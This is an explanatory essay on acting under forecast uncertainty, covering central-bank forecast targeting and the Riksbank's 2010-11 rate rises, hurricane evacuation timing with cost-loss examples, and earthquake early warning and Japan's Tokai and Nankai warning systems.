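There are two good arguments for simple rules. The first is that outsiders can check whether the bank is following one, which is much harder when policy rests on judgement. The second is that forecasters can be wrong in the same direction for years. Woodford (2007), in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, recounts the best-known case, from research by Athanasios Orphanides. In early 1975 the US Federal Reserve believed that output was as much as 15% below its sustainable level. By 1994 its staff had concluded that the gap never exceeded 5% in the 1970s. The Federal Reserve had overestimated the gap because it was slow to notice that productivity growth had fallen, and Orphanides argues that this error explains the high inflation of that decade.

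The Taylor rule would have given little protection, since it also uses the output gap. With a weight of 0.5 on the gap, a ten-point error makes the rate it prescribes five points too low. A rule avoids forecasters' errors only if it also avoids quantities that somebody has to estimate. Woodford would instead require the bank to correct its past misses, so that after a year or two of inflation above the target it would have to aim below the target for the next few years. A biased forecast could then do only limited damage before policy tightened. Norges Bank uses simple rules as a cross-check, giving some weight to the Taylor rule alongside its main model.

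### The interest-rate path behind a forecast

A central bank sets its policy rate for only a month or so at a time, but to forecast inflation it has to assume what the rate will be over all the years the forecast covers. Central banks have used three assumptions.

Until August 2004, the Bank of England's main projections assumed that its interest rate would not change. This made decisions simple, because if projected inflation was above the target in two years, the rate was too low. It also let the Bank avoid revealing its plans. But the projection could make the assumption implausible. In February 2004, as Woodford describes, the Bank projected that with the rate held at 4%, inflation would reach the 2% target in two years and then keep rising. Anyone who believed this should have expected the Bank to raise the rate within a year or so, rather than hold it at 4% as the projection assumed.

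The Bank then switched to the path that financial markets expected interest rates to follow. On that path, the February 2004 projection had inflation rising more slowly and reaching about 2% only after three years. Using the markets' path is more realistic, but it gives the committee just one path to consider. If inflation misses the target on that path, the committee still has to find a better one.

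The remaining option is for the bank to publish its own plan for the rate. New Zealand's central bank began doing this in 1997, Norway's in 2005, Sweden's in 2007 and the Czech Republic's in 2008. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's committee, objected that a committee would find it hard to agree on a whole path of future rates, and that the public might treat the path as a promise. Svensson (2001), in *The Inflation Forecast and the Loss Function*, replied that each member could draw a path and the committee could take the median for each quarter. He added that the public already accepted revisions to inflation forecasts and could accept revisions to the rate path too.

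Woodford favors forecast targeting mainly because it lets the public see how a central bank's decisions fit its target. Under the gold standard, anyone could check that a currency still bought the promised amount of gold, but the price of gold was only loosely connected to prices in general. Targets for the growth of the money supply had the same weakness. Woodford proposes that a bank state a criterion its projections must meet, publish the projections regularly and use them to explain its decisions. People could then see that inflation of 3% today was consistent with a 2% target. If they expect inflation to return to 2%, they will be slower to build the extra percentage point into prices and wages, which gives the bank more freedom to support output.

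A bank could promise every year to reach its target in two years and never get there. Woodford's solution is a criterion that applies at every horizon. Norges Bank came close to this by requiring the inflation gap and the output gap to stay in reasonable proportion, normally with opposite signs, until both had closed. The gradual policy in the table would meet Norges Bank's requirement because inflation is above the target by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points while output is below its sustainable level by the same amounts.

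### The Riksbank's rate rises of 2010 and 2011

By 2010 the Riksbank was one of the most open central banks in the world, and it published its own interest-rate path. Its rate had been 0.25% since July 2009. On 30 June 2010 its board voted for 0.5%, and further rises took the rate to 2% by July 2011. When it raised the rate to 1% in October 2010, the Riksbank's *Repo rate raised by 0.25 percentage points to 1.0 per cent* gave these forecasts:

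| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| The same, without the direct effect of mortgage rates | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Policy rate | 1.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

The official target was 2% for the measure in the first row, which would exceed 2% from 2012. But that measure includes mortgage interest, so raising the policy rate pushes it up. Svensson (2011), in *For a better monetary policy*, attributed the overshoot to the Riksbank's rate rises and preferred the second measure, which stayed below 2% throughout.

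Svensson was by then a deputy governor, and he and a colleague, Karolina Ekholm, had voted against the first rise. *Practical Monetary Policy* (Svensson, 2012) explains the reasoning. In the summer of 2010 the Riksbank expected inflation to stay below the target for most of the next three years, and it expected unemployment to stay above 6.5%, its estimate of the rate the economy could sustain. A lower interest rate would have improved both forecasts, so the two goals did not conflict. The Federal Reserve had similar forecasts that summer, but it kept its rate near zero and in November announced it would buy another $600 billion of government bonds to push down longer-term rates.

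The majority on the Riksbank's board wanted to raise the rate partly because the economy was growing strongly and had done slightly better than they had forecast in April. Svensson replied that they were confusing growth with the level of output, which was still about 5% below its 2007 peak, and that an economy needs fast growth to recover from a deep recession. Some members also worried about house prices and about household debt, which had reached about 170% of disposable income. Svensson answered that interest rates affect debt little and jobs considerably, and that limits on mortgage size would work better. Some also felt that such a low rate was abnormal and might encourage excessive risk-taking, but Svensson found no evidence of such risk-taking in Sweden.

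At first the majority seemed to be right. By July 2011 growth had been higher than forecast and unemployment had fallen further. Svensson thought this was partly because financial markets had not believed the Riksbank's path. From the beginning of 2010 to July 2011, five-year interest rates were on average about 0.85 percentage points lower than if markets had believed it. Svensson (2011) concluded that the Riksbank "did the wrong thing but was lucky", while the Federal Reserve did the right thing and was unlucky.

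The luck ended later in 2011, when demand for Swedish exports weakened. Inflation fell well below the target from the middle of 2012, and the Riksbank cut its rate to zero by late 2014 and below zero in 2015. Svensson had left the board in May 2013. According to The Local's *Ex-Riksbank official bashes rate policies* (2013), he estimated that unemployment would have been a percentage point lower if the rate had stayed at 0.25%.

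Per Jansson, also a deputy governor, defended the Riksbank in *Swedish monetary policy after the financial crisis* (Jansson, 2014). He conceded that with hindsight the rate could have been somewhat lower, but said debt had been at most a minor motive. Other forecasters had expected the same rises. In June 2011 Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research forecast a policy rate of just over 4% at the end of 2014, with inflation close to 2%. Jansson argued that nobody had foreseen how low inflation would go. He also thought that five years of near-zero rates could have fed a housing boom, a risk the Riksbank's models could not capture well.

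Jansson's strongest point is that a rate of 0.25% throughout was not the alternative before the board, since in July 2011 Svensson himself favoured a path that rose to 3.8% by mid-2014. In *Two serious mistakes in the Goodfriend and King review*, Svensson says he voted for a first step towards a much lower rate because the Riksbank's staff could not calculate the effects of a path far from the majority's. This is hard to reconcile with the estimates he gave the board at the time, which showed inflation at 2% from early 2013 under the path he favoured. The figure of one extra percentage point of unemployment therefore looks more like an upper estimate than a measure of how much his votes would have lowered unemployment.

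But Svensson's objection in 2010 didn't depend on foreseeing the low inflation of 2013 and 2014, because the Riksbank's published forecasts already justified a lower rate. That nobody foresaw the low inflation is therefore a weak defence of the first rises. The majority raised rates early because of growth, debt and a wish for normal interest rates, and gave these more weight than its own forecasts of inflation and unemployment. This makes the episode poor evidence against acting on forecasts.

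*Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015* (Goodfriend and King, 2015), an independent review for the Swedish parliament, partly supported each side. It found the rises of 2010 and 2011 "not unreasonable" on the information available, but judged that the majority had been slow to cut afterwards. It concluded that by 2012 worries about house prices and debt were keeping the rate higher than the inflation target justified. The inflation forecasts were also much too high, partly because the Riksbank assumed that foreign interest rates would rise faster than markets expected. In a passage that Svensson quotes, Goodfriend and King suggest that the majority accepted these forecasts because they supported the higher rate it wanted, even if it had little faith in them. They thought the majority should have either said openly that it was pursuing another goal or pressed for a different forecast.

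## Waiting for a better forecast: when to order a hurricane evacuation

County officials can't change a hurricane's course the way central bankers can influence inflation, so their main problem is deciding when to order an evacuation. A new and usually more accurate forecast arrives every six hours, but waiting for it uses up six hours that people may need to leave.

### From forecast to warning

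American hurricane forecasts come from the National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of NOAA. Every six hours its forecasters predict the position of a storm's centre and its strongest winds at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead, and how far winds of different speeds will extend from the centre. They then decide which stretches of coast to put under a watch or a warning. A *hurricane watch* means that hurricane conditions are possible, and a *hurricane warning* means that forecasters expect them. Forecasters issue a watch about 48 hours before they expect tropical-storm-force winds to arrive and a warning 36 hours before. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the same lead times apply to warnings of storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore.

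The Center also publishes the probability that each town will have sustained winds of at least 39, 58 or 74 mph within five days. It calculates this by generating 1,000 alternative versions of the storm, which differ from the official forecast by amounts typical of past errors. Officials have had similar figures since the 1980s. *Hurricane Elena, Gulf Coast* (National Academies, 1991) gives the example of a storm predicted to strike Apalachicola, Florida, where the probability might be 37%. The probability for Tampa, some 200 miles away, might still be 18%, which could be enough to justify acting under the cost-loss rule.

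Most people know the forecast from a map showing a *cone*. Forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre, large enough to have contained two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years. The cone is the outline around all the circles. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 45 miles at one day, 71 miles at two days and 230 miles at five, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. The circles are the same for every Atlantic storm that season, however sure the forecasters are about a particular one. The centre has about a one-in-three chance of being outside its circle at any given time. The cone also doesn't show the storm's size, so a town well outside it can still flood.

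*Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, by Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, examined how people misread the map in 2004. That August, the middle of the cone had pointed towards Tampa Bay, but Hurricane Charley turned and came ashore well to the south, still inside the cone. In 2026 the Center began testing a wider cone meant to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. It uses ellipses, which treat errors in the storm's speed separately from errors to the left or right. An official needs both, because errors in speed affect how long people have to leave, while errors to the left or right affect which county should evacuate.

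Until 2017 the Center could issue a watch or warning only after a tropical depression or storm had formed. It can now do so for a *potential tropical cyclone*, a disturbance that is not yet a tropical cyclone but may bring dangerous winds to land. Since 2025 it has also been able to publish full forecasts for these disturbances up to 72 hours before dangerous conditions reach land, even if no watch is needed yet, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*. This helps most when a storm forms close to shore, because waiting for it to form could use up most of the time available.

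### Clearance time

*Clearance time* is the number of hours from an evacuation order until the last evacuating vehicle reaches safety. It includes the time people spend packing, collecting relatives and sitting in traffic. It depends on the roads, how many people are told to leave and how many leave without being told. Officials try to finish the evacuation before tropical-storm-force winds arrive.

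Evacuating the large cities of the Texas coast before a major hurricane took 28 to 34 hours, according to *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times* (Masters, 2010). Until 2010, the National Hurricane Center issued warnings only 24 hours ahead, so Texas officials had to order an evacuation before there was a warning. The Center then lengthened the lead time to 36 hours, which gave officials two to eight hours after a warning to decide.

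### Acting now or waiting

The earlier an official has to decide, the more often the evacuation will prove unnecessary. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) measured this with a model of storm movement based on the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, then with typical clearance times at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places more than 90%. Forecasts have improved since then, so these figures may now be too high, but it is still hard to predict three days ahead whether a storm will hit a particular county.

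The cost-loss rule treats the decision as a single choice between acting and not acting, but an official watching a hurricane can also wait. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr therefore model a series of decisions six hours apart. At each one, the official either orders protection, which ends the series, or waits for the next forecast, knowing that protection will cost more later.

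This simplified example uses invented numbers. Over the years, 100 storms come within 48 hours of a county, each with a 20% chance of striking it, and 20 do. An evacuation costs $100 million. When a storm strikes, a complete evacuation prevents $1 billion of harm, counting deaths and injuries in money. The county takes 36 hours to empty, with people leaving at a steady rate. Each new forecast rules out some of the storms that will miss.

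| Order given before winds arrive | Evacuations | False alarm ratio | Residents still there in a strike | Cost of evacuations | Harm from strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 100 | 80% | None | $10.0bn | $0 | $10.0bn |
| 42 hours | 75 | 73% | None | $7.5bn | $0 | $7.5bn |
| 36 hours | 60 | 67% | None | $6.0bn | $0 | $6.0bn |
| 30 hours | 50 | 60% | One-sixth | $5.0bn | $3.3bn | $8.3bn |
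| 24 hours | 42 | 52% | One-third | $4.2bn | $6.7bn | $10.9bn |

Under the cost-loss rule, the county should evacuate when the chance of a strike exceeds 10%, so it should evacuate at 48 hours, when the chance is 20%. That is much better than never evacuating, which would cost $20 billion. But the county has 12 hours to spare, and waiting that long saves another $4 billion. Waiting six more hours after that avoids ten evacuations, saving $1 billion in total, but leaves a sixth of the residents in the path of the storms that strike.

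Regnier and Harr add one term to the cost-loss rule, so that the county should evacuate when C < pL − V. V is the value of waiting, which here is how much the county expects to save by deciding later instead of never evacuating. At 48 hours, pL is $200 million per storm. Waiting until 36 hours would cost an average of $60 million, so V is $140 million. pL − V is therefore $60 million, less than the $100 million cost of an evacuation, and the county should wait. At 36 hours, the chance of a strike has risen to one in three and pL to $333 million. The best alternative to evacuating then is to wait until 30 hours, which would cost $139 million per storm, so V is $194 million. pL − V is now $139 million, more than the cost of an evacuation, and the county should evacuate.

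The 40% saving in this example is high. *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) reports savings of up to 8% from taking later forecasts into account, in examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. The example also assumes that the county knows when the winds will arrive. If half of the storms that struck came six hours earlier than forecast, ordering at 36 hours would cost $7.7 billion and ordering at 42 hours would cost $7.5 billion. The county should then order earlier, accepting a less accurate forecast in exchange for a margin of safety.

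Faster evacuation can be as useful as better forecasting. If the county could empty in 30 hours, it could wait for one more forecast and would spend $5 billion instead of $6 billion. Regnier (2008) estimated that cutting the lead time for decisions from 72 to 48 hours in major population centres would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. *What Is Six Hours Worth* (Regnier, 2020) analysed the Center's actual forecasts from 2014 to 2018. It found that, for some regions that have to decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, every six hours cut from the required lead time could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. More buses or an agreed plan for reversing the inbound lanes of a motorway could therefore reduce false alarms even if the forecasts stayed the same.

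### Who forecasts and who orders

The National Hurricane Center issues the forecast, but a governor, mayor or county official orders the evacuation, depending on state law. This division makes sense because the same forecast has to serve many counties, and the forecasters don't know how long each takes to evacuate, which nursing homes need ambulances or what a lost weekend would cost the hotels. Officials can weigh these things and answer to voters for the result. Their orders also influence people in a way that a forecast alone may not. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017), a review of 83 studies, found that people were consistently more likely to leave under a mandatory order than under a voluntary notice.

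Forecasters also consider the decisions that depend on their forecasts. Computer models can shift back and forth from one run to the next, so the Center moves its official track gradually until it is confident that a shift is real. It gives up some accuracy because a steady forecast is easier to use for decisions such as large evacuations (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). This is sensible if officials would otherwise order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. But when a shift is real, the official track may be slow to show it, so officials who wait for the next forecast learn less from it. Publishing probabilities helps because officials can act on a growing risk before the central track points at their area.

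### Rita and Ian

In September 2005 Hurricane Rita reached Category 5 in the Gulf of Mexico, and forecasts showed it heading for the Texas coast near Galveston. Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans three weeks earlier. About 2.5 million people left the Houston area, many from places that officials had not told to evacuate. Some spent more than 24 hours in traffic in extreme heat. Rita then turned and came ashore near the Louisiana border, so Houston avoided the worst of the storm. Roughly 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas, while the storm directly killed seven.

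Rita shows that a false alarm can lead to deaths as well as expense. Leaving money aside, an evacuation that kills 100 people is worth ordering at a 20% chance of a strike only if the strike would otherwise kill more than 500. A direct hit might have killed that many on Galveston Island and the low ground behind it. It was much less likely to do so farther inland, beyond the reach of the surge, and the cars of people leaving those areas slowed down the people who most needed to leave. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, warns against treating the choice as either emptying a whole city or having everyone shelter in place. In Houston, moving fewer people would probably have been safer than waiting longer to move everyone.

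In Lee County, Florida, the dispute was over whether officials ordered an evacuation too late. Hurricane Ian came ashore there on the afternoon of Wednesday 28 September 2022 as a Category 4 storm, at almost the same place as Charley. The county had issued its first mandatory evacuation order on Tuesday morning, a little over 30 hours before landfall. Several counties to the north had issued theirs on Monday. Ian's storm surge killed 41 people, 36 of them in Lee County.

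The New York Times reported days later that the county's own plan proposed a first evacuation if there was a 10% chance of a surge more than six feet above ground, or a 60% chance of one more than three feet above ground. Setting a lower probability for the deeper water is consistent with the cost-loss rule. By Monday, forecasts gave many parts of Cape Coral and Fort Myers a 10–40% chance of a surge of more than six feet. County officials and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended the timing, saying that forecasts had pointed towards Tampa Bay and that the county acted when the track shifted.

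This is a weak defence, because the trigger depended on the probability of a surge in Lee County, not on where the middle of the track pointed. The plan called for action at 10% so that the county would not wait until it was the most likely target. It is much less certain how many people an order on Monday would have saved, because some residents stayed despite Tuesday's order and might have ignored an earlier one.

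### What better forecasts have bought

Over the past couple of decades the Center has cut the errors in its one- to three-day track forecasts by about 75%, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. In 2025 its average track error in the Atlantic was 38 miles at one day, 61 miles at two days and 186 miles at five. A small number of very poor forecasts raise these averages, and those forecasts are the most likely to lead a county to evacuate unnecessarily or fail to evacuate when it should.

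That season was also the first in which the Center used AI weather models in its daily work. These models learn patterns from past weather and past storms, whereas conventional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. The table compares average track errors in 2025, in miles, for forecasts that were available from every source:

| Time ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind's AI model | GFS, the main American physics model |
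|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 30 | 53 |
| 2 days | 57 | 48 | 91 |
| 3 days | 94 | 77 | 148 |
| 4 days | 131 | 129 | 255 |
| 5 days | 194 | 199 | 417 |

DeepMind's 48-hour forecast was as accurate as the official 36-hour forecast. By that measure, a county could have made its evacuation decision 12 hours earlier without losing accuracy, or waited and had fewer false alarms.

In 2026 DeepMind's lead grew at longer range. According to Lowry, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the Center's up to 6 September. The Atlantic evidence is thin, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one hurricane there all season, Isaias. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the conventional American and European models put its landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.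 Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. A county relying on the conventional models would have thought it had a day more than it did, which is far worse than the six-hour error in the example above.

Strength is still harder to predict. The Center's two-day forecasts of wind speed in the Atlantic had an average error of 16 mph in 2025, compared with 12 mph over the previous five years, because an unusually large share of forecasts involved storms that strengthened rapidly. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, said in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that the Center's blend of models predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind did. Strength matters for evacuations because a stronger storm can push water farther inland, so more people have to leave and the clearance time rises.

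A forecasting agency can use greater accuracy to warn a shorter stretch of coast or to issue warnings sooner. Jarrell and DeMaria, in *An Examination of Strategies to Reduce the Size of Hurricane Warning Areas*, found that the Center's average warned area grew between 1967 and 1997 even though track forecasts improved considerably. It then shrank, from an average of 455 miles of coast per hurricane warning in the 1990s to 335 miles in 2000–2006, according to Masters. At a rough cost of $1 million per mile evacuated, that saved about $120 million per warning. In 2010 the Center used its improved accuracy to issue both watches and warnings 12 hours earlier, although Masters expected the warned stretch of coast to grow again as a result.

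Those lead times have not changed since, while the cone has kept shrinking, by another 4–8% at most forecast times in 2026. It is harder to say whether warnings have also become more precise. Between 2004 and 2008, about 25% of the coast under a hurricane warning had hurricane-force winds. But Crowe, Cangialosi and Bucci (2024) point out in *Watch and Warning Verification for US-Landfalling Tropical Cyclones since 2017* that the Center checks its forecasts every year but has typically not checked its watches and warnings against the conditions that followed.

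## Detecting, predicting and raising the odds: three kinds of earthquake warning

Hurricane forecasters can watch a storm for days before it reaches land. Seismologists have nothing comparable to watch, because most earthquakes begin without any sign that anyone has learned to recognise. Governments have still tried to warn people, in three different ways:

- An *earthquake early warning* goes out once an earthquake has begun. It is a forecast of how strongly the ground will shake in the next few seconds.
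- An *earthquake prediction* is a claim that a particular earthquake will strike a stated area within a stated time, such as three days.
- A *notice of raised probability* is an official statement that a very large earthquake is more likely than usual for the next week or so, though still unlikely.

They are easy to confuse. In August 2024 many people in Japan took a notice of raised probability for a prediction.

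### How early warning works

An earthquake starts at one point on a fault and spreads along it, sending out two main kinds of wave. The faster P waves are mostly weak, while the S waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, usually bring the strong shaking. When P waves reach the nearest seismometers, a computer estimates where the earthquake is and how large it is so far. It then calculates the expected shaking in each district and sends an alert wherever that exceeds a set level, the *alert threshold*. The alert travels faster than the waves, so people some distance away may have time to get under a table, but people close to the starting point usually get no warning.

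Mexico has had an earthquake early warning system since 1991 and Japan since 2007. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert on the West Coast, which sends warnings to phone networks and apps. Boone and Rodriguez (2026) report in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* that Google's alerts for Android phones also reach countries without their own system, such as Venezuela.

Someone who wants alerts only for strong shaking will get less notice than someone who accepts alerts for weak shaking. The reason, according to *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018), is that large and small earthquakes start in the same way, so a warning system can't tell from the first second of shaking how big an earthquake will become and has to follow its growth. An earthquake must reach about magnitude 6.7 to cause light shaking 100 kilometres away, and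 an ideal system could recognise one that size 4 seconds after it starts. The S waves need 29 seconds to cover that distance, so people there could have 25 seconds of warning. To cause shaking five times as strong 65 kilometres away, an earthquake must reach about magnitude 8, which the system could recognise only after 18 seconds, when the S waves have almost arrived.

Minson and colleagues also considered an earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and breaks the San Andreas fault south towards San Francisco, until it reaches magnitude 8. They expressed shaking as a percentage of the acceleration due to gravity.

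| Alert threshold in San Francisco | Earliest possible alert | Magnitude by then | Warning before shaking of that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (light) | 20 seconds after the start | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5% | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20% (very strong) | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

This is close to the best case for early warning, because the earthquake starts far from the city and the imaginary system has no delays. But 20 seconds after it starts, the earthquake would be more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8. Anyone who chooses the 2% threshold will therefore get many alerts for earthquakes that do no damage.

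### Who should accept false alerts

Whether those extra alerts are worth having depends on how disruptive it is to respond to them. Men-Andrin Meier, who co-wrote the paper, listed some responses that cause little disruption in a USGS release, such as taking cover, slowing trains, putting down saws or chemicals and backing away from warehouse racks.

A formula set out in *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* extends the cost-loss rule to this choice. Let r be the loss that acting would prevent divided by the cost of acting. Let f be the number of false alerts for each correct one, and m the number of missed earthquakes for each correct alert. The share of the preventable loss that a user saves, after paying for every response, is

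(1 − (f + 1)/r) / (m + 1)

Suppose ten damaging earthquakes strike a city over many years. With a high alert threshold, the system catches five of them and sends 20 false alerts. With a low one, it catches eight and sends 72 false alerts. If acting on an alert costs a hundredth of the loss it can prevent, a user who acts on every alert avoids 72% of their total losses with the low threshold and 48% with the high one, after subtracting the cost of acting. If acting costs an eighth of the loss, the high threshold still saves 19%, but the low one leaves the user 20% worse off than having no system.

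In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) found that even a system with an earthquake's exact size and position would often mispredict the shaking in a given place, and would miss damaging shaking more often than it raised a false alert. The best overall strategy they found was to alert people even when the expected shaking was well below the level that does damage, and to accept many false alerts.

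California's MyShake app sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more to places likely to feel weak shaking, while alerts through the phone networks require magnitude 5.0 and light shaking, according to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*. In June 2026, people in Oakland and Berkeley got alerts for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake far to the north and felt little or nothing. The system had worked as intended, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes the alerts to the low threshold.

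### Alerts caused by faults

Early on 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and California received alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that never happened. The automatic report (ShakeAlert, 2025) listed about 7 seconds of warning before moderate shaking in Carson City and about 12 in Reno. The alerts reached the San Francisco Bay Area, hundreds of miles away, and five members of Congress wrote to USGS to ask what safeguards it had (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

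USGS gave its preliminary findings in January. The system had misread data from five seismometers near the state border as a single earthquake. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres were faulty. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) says the software had safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient in this case".

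A year earlier, the system had performed well in a real earthquake in the same region. ShakeAlert (2024) recorded a first alert 16 seconds after the earthquake began, with the correct magnitude of 5.7 and a location 5 kilometres off. A safeguard that waited for more stations might have stopped the false alert, but it would also have delayed the real one. USGS wants to improve the software without slowing it down.

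Japan's warning system failed more dramatically on 16 October 2026, when a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck deep under Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The Japan Meteorological Agency's system placed it near the Kuril Islands, closer to Japan, and estimated its magnitude at 9.9, above the 9.5 of the largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960. The alert went to millions of phones, as CNA reported in *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026), and disrupted some train services. The system had forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, but the strongest recorded was 1. The agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026).

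The false alert had two causes. A programming defect let the system use one position to calculate the magnitude and another to calculate the shaking. A mistake during an update also made the magnitude calculation include earthquakes too far from the stations. The agency had corrected both by 17 November, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*.

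A higher alert threshold would not have prevented either alert, because both estimates were well above the thresholds in use. A rule to reject any magnitude above the record would have caught the Japanese error, but not the one in Nevada. In a third case, in Sichuan in August 2026, a private laboratory in Chengdu acted too hastily, sending an alert for magnitude 7.7 five seconds after an earthquake began. Its estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that, according to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026). The true magnitude was 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have avoided the exaggerated alert, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake the people nearest to it would have lost two seconds of a very short warning.

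### Japan's law for a predicted earthquake

The seismologist Robert Geller points out in *The 'Imminent' Nankai Trough Mega Quake* (2019) that a prediction, unlike a forecast, gives no probability. In 1978 Japan passed a law that relied on a prediction.

The law concerned Tokai, a densely populated region on the coast between Tokyo and Osaka. In 1969 Kiyoo Mogi, also of the University of Tokyo, had pointed out that its last great earthquake was in 1854. Neighbouring stretches of the same plate boundary had broken in 1944 and 1946, and surveys showed strain building up in the section that had not. In 1976 another seismologist's model of the expected earthquake got wide press coverage and alarmed residents. According to a 2016 editorial in The Japan Times, even the government's disaster-prevention agency was reluctant to legislate, because there was little evidence that anyone could predict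 an earthquake just before it struck. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda is thought to have pushed the law through.

Strain meters several hundred metres underground, eventually at 27 sites, measured how the rock stretched and compressed. If at least three sites showed a change, a committee of six experts met to judge whether the earthquake was imminent. If they decided it was, the head of the Meteorological Agency told the prime minister, who called a cabinet meeting and decided whether to issue a warning statement.

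The statement would have closed much of the region. Trains would stop, including the bullet trains between Tokyo and Osaka, and police would keep traffic out. Banks, post offices, department stores and supermarkets would close, hospitals would turn away outpatients, and schools would send children home. Mogi (2004), in *Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake*, compares this to martial law and doubts that the country could have endured it for more than a few days.

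### Mogi's middle level

Mogi joined the committee when it began and became its chairman in 1991, but he already thought it faced an impossible choice. Instruments had rarely recorded clear signs before past earthquakes. There was no reliable record of Tokai breaking on its own, as the plan expected, so nobody knew what signs to look for. Much of the fault also lay under the sea, where there were few instruments. The committee would probably see ambiguous signs. If it recommended a warning, it would probably shut down the region for nothing, and if it held back because a shutdown was so expensive, the earthquake might come without warning.

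In 1987 he proposed a "gray" warning between the two. Trains and cars would slow down instead of stopping, while banks, hospitals and schools stayed open. Households would secure their furniture and turn off the gas. Communities would agree on these measures in advance.

The cost-loss rule supports him. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs ¥500 billion and would prevent ¥1,000 billion of harm if the earthquake came, while milder measures cost ¥10 billion and would prevent ¥400 billion. The shutdown pays only if the chance of an earthquake is above 50%, but the milder measures pay above 2.5%. If strange readings put the chance at 10%, a shutdown would cost ¥500 billion to prevent an average of ¥100 billion of harm. The milder measures would cost ¥10 billion to prevent an average of ¥40 billion, and a committee that can only choose between a shutdown and nothing has to give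 up that average net saving of ¥30 billion.

Adding the milder level also raises the probability needed to justify the shutdown. Once trains are running slowly and furniture is secure, the shutdown costs another ¥490 billion and prevents only another ¥600 billion of harm, so it is worth ordering only if the forecast has more than an 82% chance of coming true. The less often forecasts come true, the less the response should cost, so officials can still make a forecast useful by choosing a cheaper response when seismologists can't improve it.

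One drawback of a middle level is that a committee that fears blame for either mistake can always choose it. According to Mogi, the agency had a somewhat different objection, which was that the government should not act at all until it knew whether the situation was black or white. Other critics told him that scientists should keep out of administration. He replied that scientists shared responsibility for the effects of their warnings. In March 1996 he resigned as chairman to draw public attention to the problem, and the newspapers covered it widely.

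The government began to revise the plan in 2003, loosening the restrictions and preparing a cautionary notice to come before the full warning. The official outline from Japanese Law Translation now includes two lower-level notices before the prime minister's declaration.

In August 2017 a government panel concluded that it was difficult to predict the time, place and size of a great earthquake in the region with much certainty, and later that year the government replaced the Tokai system. In almost four decades the Tokai earthquake never came, the committee never declared it imminent, and no prime minister issued the warning, so the system had no false alarms and no misses. That record doesn't show whether the strain meters would have given useful notice. Geller thinks that they could not have, and accuses the government of misleading the public about prediction for 40 years. The law had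 still not been repealed when he wrote in 2019.

### Notices for the Nankai Trough

The replacement covers the whole Nankai Trough, an undersea zone 800 kilometres long that runs from Shizuoka, in the Tokai region, to the southern tip of Kyushu. The agency no longer needs to find signs that an earthquake is about to start. It mainly waits for one large earthquake and then warns that a larger one may follow, which past earthquakes show to be possible but rare. This is an observed trigger. Since 2019 there have been two levels, with measures far milder than those of 1978:

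| Warning | What sets it off | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tokai warning statement (1978) | Experts judge that the earthquake is imminent | Stop trains, close banks and shops, send children home |
| Mogi's proposed mild warning (1987) | Unclear signs that worry the experts | Slow down trains and cars, keep everything open |
| Nankai Trough "Megathrust Earthquake Alert" | An earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or more in the zone | Evacuate some high-risk areas for a week |
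| Nankai Trough "Megathrust Earthquake Attention" | An earthquake of magnitude 7.0 to 8.0 in the zone | Carry on with daily life, recheck preparations, be ready to leave |

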